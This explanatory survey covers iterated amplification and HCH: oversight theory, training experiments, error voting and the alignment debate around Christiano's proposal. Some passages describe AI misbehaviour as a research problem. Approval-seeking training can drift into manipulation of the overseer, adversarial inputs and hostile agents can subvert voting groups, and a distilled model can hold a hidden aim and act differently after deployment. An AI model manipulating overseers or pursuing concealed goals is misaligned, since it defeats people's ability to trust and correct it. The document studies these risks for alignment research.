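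In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked what people could achieve with ten levels of delegation, ten questions per person and one day each. A full tree of this size has about 1.1 billion workers, who would do 3 million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that getting from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark", at least if workers could use pointers, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level. A convincing answer would need that kind of detail to show how workers with one day each could get past the calculus, however many of them there are.

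The *FAQ* discusses a similar case, in which people who don't know calculus have to build a rocket. It suggests that strong HCH could manage this because knowledge would accumulate in the shared memory while the people acted as workers, like ants in a colony. Its author admits to being somewhat confused about the details.

It also argues more generally that enough reflection can make up for limited ability. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes the work take 100 times as long. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or 2 billion years. Christiano thinks that most people above some threshold of intelligence can reason about anything, given enough time, and that chimpanzees can't.

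The arithmetic is fine, but each step assumes that extra time can replace extra insight, which is the point in dispute. The argument also depends on people who remember for centuries what they have learned, whereas every worker in the textbook example starts from scratch.

In one sense the textbook is clearly within reach, since workers with pointers could run any program able to write it. But that would use their judgement no more than running a chess program by hand would. The *FAQ* lists as an open problem whether people can safely decompose every task without in effect building "an aligned AGI built out of human transistors" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). So the textbook is an obstruction only if we require that trustworthy people understand the steps. For experiments with human workers, Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction was a concept slightly too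 complicated for any one of them. He said ordinary ways of collaborating mostly don't address this problem.

### Universality

An AI system might work out something that the people overseeing it can't. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asked whether some kinds of reasoning work well but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows whatever the system it oversees knows.

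Shah's Alignment Newsletter (2020) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to write original fiction but copies from a book. Even an overseer smarter than the system might miss this, because it can't search every book ever written. A universal overseer would have all the information the system has, including that it copied, and could penalise the copying.

Shah also sketches what universality would guarantee. Suppose the overseer rewards each action by how good it expects the results to be, and the system always picks the action with the higher reward. If the system picks action 1 over action 2, the overseer must expect action 1 to turn out better. If we trust the overseer's beliefs over the system's and our own, we should expect the same.

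To make this precise, Christiano needed a way to say what a program "believes". He takes the overseer's answers to questions at face value. The system under oversight might not report everything, so he allows any reasonable way of interpreting its computation as beliefs. For example, if a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 had that number been composite, we can say that it knows the number is prime. The difficult computation must happen in the program rather than in the interpretation. A program that answers "yes" to everything, for instance, doesn't know that Fermat's last theorem is true.

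Next he needed to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Requiring it to be more accurate about everything would be too strict, because even learning a true fact can push some estimates the wrong way. Hearing that the street is wet makes you more confident that it rained, even if somebody had just washed the street. Christiano instead defines "better informed" from the point of view of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for the two sets of beliefs. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets,

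𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of X is the value they expect 𝔼¹ to assign to X. If they learn that the chance of a flood is 70% under 𝔼¹ and 20% under 𝔼², their own estimate is 70%.

No single overseer can dominate every possible program, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the program. One of his targets was for a version of HCH with budget kn to dominate the same version with budget n, for some constant k. Overseeing a system would then take only a fixed multiple of the resources needed to run it.

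The hardest systems to oversee are those that work without anyone knowing why. Christiano describes a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off one entry. People can check that entry against past prices. The other entries might contain true and useful information about the world, but nobody has said what they represent, and a universal overseer would have to find out. He hoped a careful reasoner could do this by looking for the interpretation that best explains both the constraints and the successful predictions, though he called this discussion pretty speculative. *Debate update* describes a similar difficulty, concluding that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check, so people may need to trust what models have learned from their data.

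Christiano's definition also makes universality depend on who is judging. An overseer can't be universal from your point of view unless it knows everything you know. Schemes that show each worker very little, such as meta-execution, have trouble meeting this requirement because their workers can't use knowledge that people can apply only when they see a lot at once, as with the long strings in the random-function example.

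A universal overseer would still leave some risks. Shah gives the example of a system that behaves well until somebody factors a particular very large number. The overseer knows what the system knows during training, but at that point the system can't really be said to "know" that it will misbehave later. The definition of universality is about what we would believe, so it also permits trust in arguments that are convincing but invalid. Christiano hoped that showing people only a restricted range of inputs would help with this, but that restriction makes the loss of know-how harder to avoid. He didn't think any of the practical schemes he listed was likely to be universal without additional mechanisms.

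### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei used it to estimate how far a human judge's reach could extend. They replaced the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applied the same method to amplification in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), and improved one of the results later that month in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

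| Method | Class it reaches | Problems in the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the person | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Amplification without pointers (weak HCH) | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Amplification with pointers (strong HCH) | R | Everything a computer can decide in finite time |

A computation with exponentially many steps can fill a tape far too long to write in a question, so the proof for EXP has workers ask about one square of the tape at a time. A worker who needs the symbol on square x after t steps asks a few questions about the tape after t − 1 steps and applies the machine's rules. After zero steps, the answer comes straight from the original problem. The questions stay short even if the computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, because the step number has at most 31 digits. Hubinger's earlier proof put the entire tape into each question, so it covered only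 PSPACE, the problems that need a polynomial amount of memory. Debate also reaches PSPACE. With pointers, workers can pass on a tape of any length, which extends the result to R.

The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the person can solve every problem in P without error, that the trained model is optimal, and that consulting it takes the person only as long as writing the question and reading the answer. Reaching a class means that some strategy for the person would make an optimal model's answers correct, even if the person couldn't check them. The results are also lower bounds, so a method might reach further than its proof shows.

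Readers of Hubinger's first post argued over what this implies about people. One pointed out that he could solve small cases of a logic problem believed to lie outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed time and patience. Another reader noted that a problem can be in P without anybody knowing how to solve it. For example, printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem takes constant time for a program that already contains the proof. For the same reason, these theorems don't help with the textbook. They assume that the person already has a suitable strategy, but the people without calculus still have to find one.

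A third reader argued that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal models in these proofs, so safety arguments about optimal models don't cover real ones. Hubinger accepted that such arguments don't necessarily carry over, and said people would need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal. He described the proofs as something like analogies for comparing how powerful the proposals are in theory. That seems about right. The proofs do show that pointers matter, and that short questions are less of a limit than they appear.

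Some standard mathematical tools are also hard to apply to human judgement. In a classic method for checking a long computation, a powerful system proves the result to a weak verifier by answering a series of questions. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), earlier results of this kind fail when the computation consults an outside source such as human judgement. The paper gives new methods that work if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, or if the source is a low-degree polynomial, a function so regular that relatively few of its values determine all the others. The random function f is the opposite extreme, since knowing any number of its values doesn't help predict the next. Human judgement is presumably somewhere in between, so the first condition looks more realistic.

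Even that condition is hard to meet if people make the same mistakes repeatedly. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explains that the theory of debate starts from a huge computation, typically a tree of human judgements, which would give a safe answer if anyone could run it in full. The theorems are about getting that answer with less computation. If people throughout the tree share a blind spot, the full computation could be wrong too.

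## Training a model on the amplified system

An amplified system is too slow to amplify again, so each round needs a fast model to replace it. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, trains this model to give the answers that the amplified system would give. The model then becomes the helper in a better amplified system.

### The training loop

H is a human expert and X is the model in training. Amplify^H(X) is H together with several copies of X that H can consult. H′ is a second model that learns to predict what H would do, so a person doesn't have to take part in every example. H′ only has to choose sub-questions and combine the replies, which should take much less data to learn than answering whole questions.

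Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with help from X, asking a fixed number of sub-questions each time. The system records every decision H makes.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs, learning to give the final answer without asking anything.

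One of the test problems amounts to tracking a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose a machine always rearranges 64 cards in the same way, and the question is where the card in position 5 will be after 13 shuffles. H can look up where a single shuffle sends any position, and has a rule for halving the number of shuffles:

1. H asks X where position 5 goes after 6 shuffles. X replies 40.
2. H asks X where position 40 goes after 6 shuffles. X replies 22.
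3. H looks up where one shuffle sends position 22, and finds 9.

H answers 9. Once H′ has learned the rule, it follows the same steps, and X trains on the resulting example, which pairs the question (position 5, 13 shuffles) with the answer 9.

X starts out answering at random, so at first that 9 is almost certainly wrong, and X trains on it anyway. But questions about 2 or 3 shuffles need only look-ups, so the composite can get them right without X. Once X has learned those, the composite can handle 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. The old wrong answers disappear because the system discards each question-answer pair after about ten uses and generates new ones with the improved X.

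Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target, since X learns to match the composite and every improvement in X also improves the composite. X was always less accurate than the composite. At each level, the composite was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because it needs several correct replies from X to give one correct answer. For example, if X answers questions about 6 shuffles correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, two replies are both right about 96% of the time. To keep training stable, the composite used a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one.

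Following H's rule at every level would take 63 look-ups for 63 shuffles, no better than tracking the card one shuffle at a time. A trained X answers directly. It learns from final answers without being trained on the sub-questions behind them, so it may find a different method that treats the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues wanted this flexibility because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving them together. This flexibility also means people can't assume the finished model reasons in the steps H used.

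### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human H.

| Problem | What X has to find | How H divides it | Calls to H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powers | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of one rearrangement of 64 items | Halve the number of repeats | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one of 64 variables, most of them defined from two others | Find the values of those two | 6,000 |
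| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the tree containing a given point, among 64 points | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

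A comparison model was trained on the true answers. Iterated amplification learned all five problems and was at worst modestly slower than this model. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. These figures count different things, because X also trained on a huge number of answers. But iterated amplification produced those answers itself, and only the calls to H would take up a person's time.

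Producing the answers roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trained on it about ten times, so producing an answer took about as much computation as training on it. A second worker produced the answers in parallel, so training took no longer overall.

The shortest-path problem works differently from the card example. To find the first step of a route, H asks X for a suggestion. H then asks X again or picks a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever of the two suggestions X rates as closer to the destination. A tree of workers following this rule would never finish, because each would pass on the question unchanged. The training loop can use the rule because X always gives some answer, however bad, that H can try to improve.

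Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn messy decompositions. They could measure success easily only because a program can compute the right answers to these problems. X also needs practice on every kind of question that H might ask along the way. This practice is easy to supply for a shuffling problem, because its parts are smaller shuffling problems. For a transit plan, somebody would have to supply practice questions about every part, such as interest rates, disruption from building work and waiting times.

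The experiments show that the loop can be stable. X learned from answers that it had helped to produce, and these became more accurate without anyone supplying the true ones. But H's look-ups were always correct and its rules were sound. People working on a transit plan would find it hard to be that reliable.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

A similar loop had already worked for board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "expert" is a search that simulates 10,000 games before each move. A neural network, the "apprentice", learns to choose the expert's moves without searching. The apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

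In an early test, a search guided by an apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. The apprentice without search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to copy.

Anthony and colleagues note that progress depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. This qualifies Christiano and colleagues' argument in the 2018 paper that amplification only has to help a little, so ten copies of X that together do 10% better than one copy would still provide a useful training signal. That is true if training preserves most of the improvement, but if training loses more than amplification gained, the next round starts from a worse position than the last.

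*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses the same kind of loop. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in all three games. Both AlphaZero and the Hex program depend on an external objective, since the rules determine who won each game and the search uses these results to identify good moves. Iterated amplification has no external objective and relies only on H's choices.

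Christiano discussed this difference in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an October 2017 essay about AlphaZero's predecessor. He argued that using search to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment, but that letting a nearly aligned policy think for longer might. A commenter pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, which provides a signal that iterated amplification lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

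### Imitation and approval

In the 2018 experiments, X imitated the composite's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the composite and training X to maximise it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls the first method imitative amplification and the second approval-based amplification.

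Imitation and approval training produce different systems. Perfect imitation would give HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Approval training gives a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to get the approval of a person who relies on an older model. As with ordinary human approval, this could make the trained model more capable than imitation would, but it also rewards ideas that are convincing but bad. If the flaws in those ideas take a long time to appear, the method can look better than it is.

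Hubinger also mentions a way to get HCH by training on approval. The person scores each answer by how close it is to the one they would have given before seeing it. This presumably gives up the chance of ideas that no person would have had, since those would score poorly.

### Summarising whole books

The first large test on language used both kinds of training. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words.

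A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each passage with its summaries of earlier ones as context. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually three levels above the passages.

People trained a single model to write the summaries at every level. They first wrote summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries and used reinforcement learning to train it towards the kind they preferred. A person could judge a summary of half a book by reading only the shorter summaries it was based on, which the model had already written. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, together more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 small tasks, people could have summarised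 at most 2,000 whole books.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average. On BookSum, a benchmark of book summaries, the best version scored 43.2 for word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier model.

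Training on the upper levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first section of each book summarized whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree. Further training on the full tree then made the largest model noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They did find that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries beneath it were incoherent, so a judge who relies on a model's earlier work is limited by the quality of that work.

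Dividing the books also caused errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Raters compared each summary only with the text it was written from, so a rater at the next level would have had no reason to mark the proposal as an error. Wu and colleagues wanted raters to be able to consult the original book, but didn't allow it because the models had short context windows and it would have made more work for raters.

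The project also left out the last step of iterated amplification, which would have been to train a model to go directly from a book to its summary. That would have required a much longer context window. Models can now read a whole book at once, so novels no longer need to be summarised this way. The method's difficulties still matter for work too large for any one model or person to take in.

### Models that train on their own thinking

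Since 2025, developers have used the loop to make language models more capable. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) presents models that the company trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", another name for iterated amplification. To amplify a model, Deep Cogito gives it more computation, for example to reason step by step, sample several answers and check them. The company then trains the results into the model's parameters, and the improved model can think more effectively in the next round. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a Llama model of the same size that had learned from a model with 405 billion.

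Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters. The model matched DeepSeek's latest R1 reasoning model with chains of reasoning that were 60% shorter. Deep Cogito attributes the shorter chains to a better intuition for which line of reasoning to follow, and says it trained this intuition by giving feedback on the thinking as well as the final answer. The company spent less than $3.5 million training all eight of its models. It compared them with other developers' models, so the results don't separate the effect of repeating the loop from the effects of data and starting models.

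Repeated self-distillation can help up to a point, even without new data, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The survey describes STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes out its reasoning and is then trained on the attempts that reach the correct answer. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports four rounds of distillation for a small Llama model on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2% and 62.1%, then fell to 61.0%, so most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

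Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, found that performance can also collapse. They studied agents that attempt household tasks in a text simulation and then summarise what happened. The teacher is the agent with that summary available, and the student is the same agent learning to act as the teacher would without it. After each round, the student becomes the next teacher. They tested two existing methods, OEL and SDPO, the second of which comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The figures are success rates for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on tasks unlike those in training:

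| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDPO | 57.0 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| OEL | 57.0 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

Both original methods helped at first but left the agent worse than it had started by the third round. One likely reason is that the students became worse teachers. Training rewarded them for acting well without a summary, and they gradually lost the ability to use one. ReSAIL concentrates training on the steps where the summary most changes the teacher's choice, and keeps the student's behaviour with a summary close to the teacher's. In a test on a smaller model, success with a summary fell from 61.5% after the first round to 44.8% after the third without this second measure, but rose from 58.9% to 70.3% with it. The decline resembles the case Shah raised about reachability, in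 which a policy that does better on its own is a worse building block for the next amplification.

Correct answers can also be bad training material. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems. Without help, the model solved 30% and wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer. When shown a full solution, it solved 98% and wrote about 1,900 tokens per answer, and its use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from about 183 per answer to 9.

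They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell only from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the answers it had written without help, but fell to 20.2% after training on those it had written with a solution in view. The model had learned a confident style that works only for someone who already has the solution, and it stopped expressing the doubts that help it notice mistakes. The same kind of training improved results in chemistry, so the damage depends on the task. For iterated amplification, this suggests that X should be able to follow the composite's working without the composite's advantages.

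A model can drift in other ways when it trains on its own text. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a model that repeatedly trained on its own rewrites of passages produced shorter and safer rewrites, and its performance declined. The paper suggests keeping the original passage in the training data. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) also mentions mixing real data into each round. Both remedies add information from outside the loop, like the look-ups in the 2018 experiments and the winner of each game in AlphaZero. Models may become less aligned as well as less capable, as *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports.

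### What current systems keep from the alignment proposal

These systems still alternate between a slow, better version of a model and a fast copy of it. They also keep the advantage of not needing a separate, stronger teacher, because the model learns from its own extra thinking.

They mostly drop the human coordinator. The 2018 design needed a person because nothing else defined a good answer, but Deep Cogito describes no such person. The standard then has to come from another source, such as an answer key, a checking program or the model's existing judgement. An answer key or checking program doesn't help with the transit plan. The model's judgement covers more tasks, and Deep Cogito says it uses its method in all domains. But that judgement comes from earlier training, and repeating the loop could reinforce its mistakes.

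Christiano thought in 2017 that letting a policy think for longer might be enough, so leaving out the person doesn't by itself contradict his proposal. He did require the policy to already "want" to be aligned in some sense. Deep Cogito calls its method an alignment strategy, but its evidence is about capability, and no step in the loop it describes tests this condition.

Most of these systems also no longer divide a question into separate sub-questions. A model that reasons at length works more like Ought's relay, in which each worker continues from the notes so far. People can read the model's reasoning and see some of what a tree of sub-questions would show them. But when training shortens the reasoning, as it did in Deep Cogito's largest model, people have less to read. The 2018 method has the same weakness, since a trained X answers without producing any sub-questions to inspect.

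## How errors and bad aims spread through an amplified system

Suppose a task has 1,000 necessary steps, and each fails with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If three workers try each step separately and the system takes the majority answer, a step fails only if at least two of the three tries fail. The probability of that is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million. The whole task now succeeds about 99.7% of the time, for three times the work. Larger trees need more votes. At the same failure rate, the ten-level tree of 88,573 workspaces described earlier would almost never succeed without voting, and would succeed about 77% of the time with three tries per workspace.

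Voting helps only to the extent that workers fail independently. Suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three workers, such as a misleading sentence in the question. Voting can't remove these shared failures, which have a probability of 0.0001 per step, so the task can succeed at most 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the time. If every failure is shared, the success rate is 37% again. Voting can also increase errors. If each worker independently gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, and caching repeats a recorded mistake wherever the same workspace comes up.

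Training on the results compounds the problem. Suppose an amplified system calls a model ten times, the model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and one bad answer spoils the result. The result is then bad 9.6% of the time. A model that copies this system perfectly will also give bad answers 9.6% of the time, so the next amplified system fails 63% of the time and the one after that more than 99.99%.

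### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) before their success rate dropped to zero.

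The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to a language model for every move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER keeps sampling answers to the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

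p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four would give 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Assigning several moves to each call takes far more computation, because the amount needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and a lead of three. MAKER solved the puzzle without error.

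It also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens, since a confused model tended to repeat itself. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they made it more likely that the first two votes on a step were both wrong. Discarding them reduced these shared errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

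The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call had to work out a plan. Each step has one right answer, short enough for software to count votes by exact match, and the position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs. The researchers also knew every right answer in advance, so they could measure p on a sample of steps and choose k before the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can execute a plan, not whether they can find one. In preliminary work, they also had agents vote on how to split a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

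### Reliability amplification

Two good transit plans hardly ever match word for word, so counting identical answers doesn't work for them. In October 2016, Christiano posed the more general problem of how to use several copies of a policy that usually behaves well to build one that misbehaves less often. He called this reliability amplification. He pictured the policy as a lottery that produces an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε.

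He proposed drawing three agents, letting them talk, having each suggest an action, and then having them vote for every suggestion they approve of. If ε = 1%, about 3% of groups contain exactly one hostile agent. If these groups picked a suggestion at random, they would pick the hostile one a third of the time, and the failure rate would still be 1%. So the method works only if the two aligned agents can recognise good suggestions better than chance. If they reduce the hostile agent's success from one in three to one in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

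Errors are easier to correct in ordinary computers than in an amplified system because every working computer gives the same answer. Christiano imagined a policy that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't tell that the others' answers are also good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Errors are even harder to correct over a series of decisions. When three agents have different long-term plans, choosing one agent's first move commits the group to that agent, and the others can't take over if it fails. They would need a shared plan that any of them could continue.

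The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a hostile agent much smarter than the other two could steer them towards a suggestion with a flaw that neither can see. Agents who spend time arguing also have less time for the task, so making the group more reliable this way makes it less capable.

Christiano hoped that alternating capability amplification with reliability amplification would improve both capability and reliability. If the capability step multiplies the failure rate by ten, and a majority vote of three agents then reduces a rate of ε to about 3ε², a policy that starts at 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. One that starts at 5% rises to 50%, where the vote is no more reliable than a single agent. He thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that the gains would outweigh the losses. He wrote that without reliability amplification, cascading failures could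 be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

### Security amplification

Some inputs, such as a trick, a threat, or a persuasive but unsound argument, may make every copy misbehave every time. A model that imitates people will inherit these weaknesses, and a system that searches hard for approval is likely to find them. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the problem of making such inputs harder to find. He cared more about how hard they are to find than how common they are, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

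His main idea was meta-execution, in which no worker sees the whole input. He imagined a worker who fails badly on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a separate worker reads each word and the rest handle only pointers, no one has to read the whole phrase. An attacker would then have to get the workers to produce the phrase themselves, which they can make harder by randomly varying their wording.

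Bad arguments are harder to defuse, because somebody has to judge whether each step follows. An argument might convince the group, and convince it again when it reviews how it was persuaded, and at every further review. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that passed all those reviews should count as a trick.

He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible. One reader had argued that because meta-execution can run any program, the whole system can remain vulnerable even when no fragment corrupts the worker who reads it.

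### The inductive argument for alignment

The case for trusting the whole sequence of models, and not just the first, is an argument by induction:

1. The first overseer is trustworthy.
2. If a model is trustworthy, the amplified system built from it is trustworthy.
3. If an amplified system is trustworthy, the model distilled from it is trustworthy.

If all three premises hold, every later model is trustworthy. But they have to hold almost without exception. If amplification and distillation each preserved trustworthiness 95% of the time, independently, the chance that it would survive ten rounds, or twenty steps, would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

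The first overseer is a person or a group of people. People have long experience of deciding whom to trust, but they are also easy to manipulate and have conflicting values. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes how even a well-meaning overseer could do damage. If she distrusts whoever will supervise the later rounds, she might use her current models to push them in what she thinks is the right direction, and training would then copy the manipulation.

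The same essay questions what it would mean for amplification to preserve alignment. A spam filter is safe as long as it can't affect which messages people send and receive. If it gains that power, somebody has to examine it again. The induction requires each model to be trustworthy on new tasks and with new options, which is much harder to establish than continued trustworthiness on the old ones. A commenter replied that Christiano wanted to preserve something simpler than a full set of values, which he calls corrigibility and which roughly means trying to help the user and keep the user in control. Corrigibility might be easier to learn than values and tolerate more mistakes, though the commenter warned that this could turn out to be an illusion.

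Amplification can also introduce an aim that nobody had. In one of the essay's examples, a person runs several copies of a model and stops as soon as one offers a plan she likes. The next model learns to produce such plans quickly. After a few more rounds, training may select for whatever wins her approval fastest, including manipulation.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, pressed this point in 2018. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contains his objections and Christiano's replies.

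Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows only English produces fluent Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use the room to order the dish he likes. In the same way, good people who operate the parts of a huge computation can't make it serve good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

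His test case resembled the relativity textbook. He asked how workers who each had one day and knew no calculus could invent Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical method for training neural networks, without running a program they didn't understand.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts guarantee an aligned whole. He wrote that unalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but the result of specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores well on some measure, such as training a model to win approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still set up a harmful search together, which would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual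 work, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

The reply gives people something definite to look for, but it is not a guarantee. An overseer who stops at the first plan she likes creates an optimisation pressure without meaning to, and in a tree of a million workers it may go unnoticed. Christiano's plan therefore needs a way to detect such pressures as well as a rule against adding them.

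Yudkowsky also pointed out that iterated amplification, unlike AlphaZero, has no outside measure of success. He argued that without one, a system can get no further than its own judgement would eventually take it. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation. An exact copy of a good person is as trustworthy as that person, whereas a system trained to score well may also do other things. For example, it's easy to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out phone signals. But exact imitation takes more ability than the original has. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. So a machine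 able to copy people exactly would already be dangerously powerful, and an inexact copy isn't guaranteed to be as trustworthy as the original.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with some view into the model's thinking, along with methods for preventing rare disasters. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

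### What distillation can change

Distillation looks like the weakest step, because training checks a model's answers but not how it arrives at them. Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether we would be happy with a model that pursued its training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether the trained model actually pursues that objective. With imitation, the objective is to answer as a tree of people would, and that may be a good objective. A model could still learn some other aim that leads to the same answers during training, and act differently once its situation changes.

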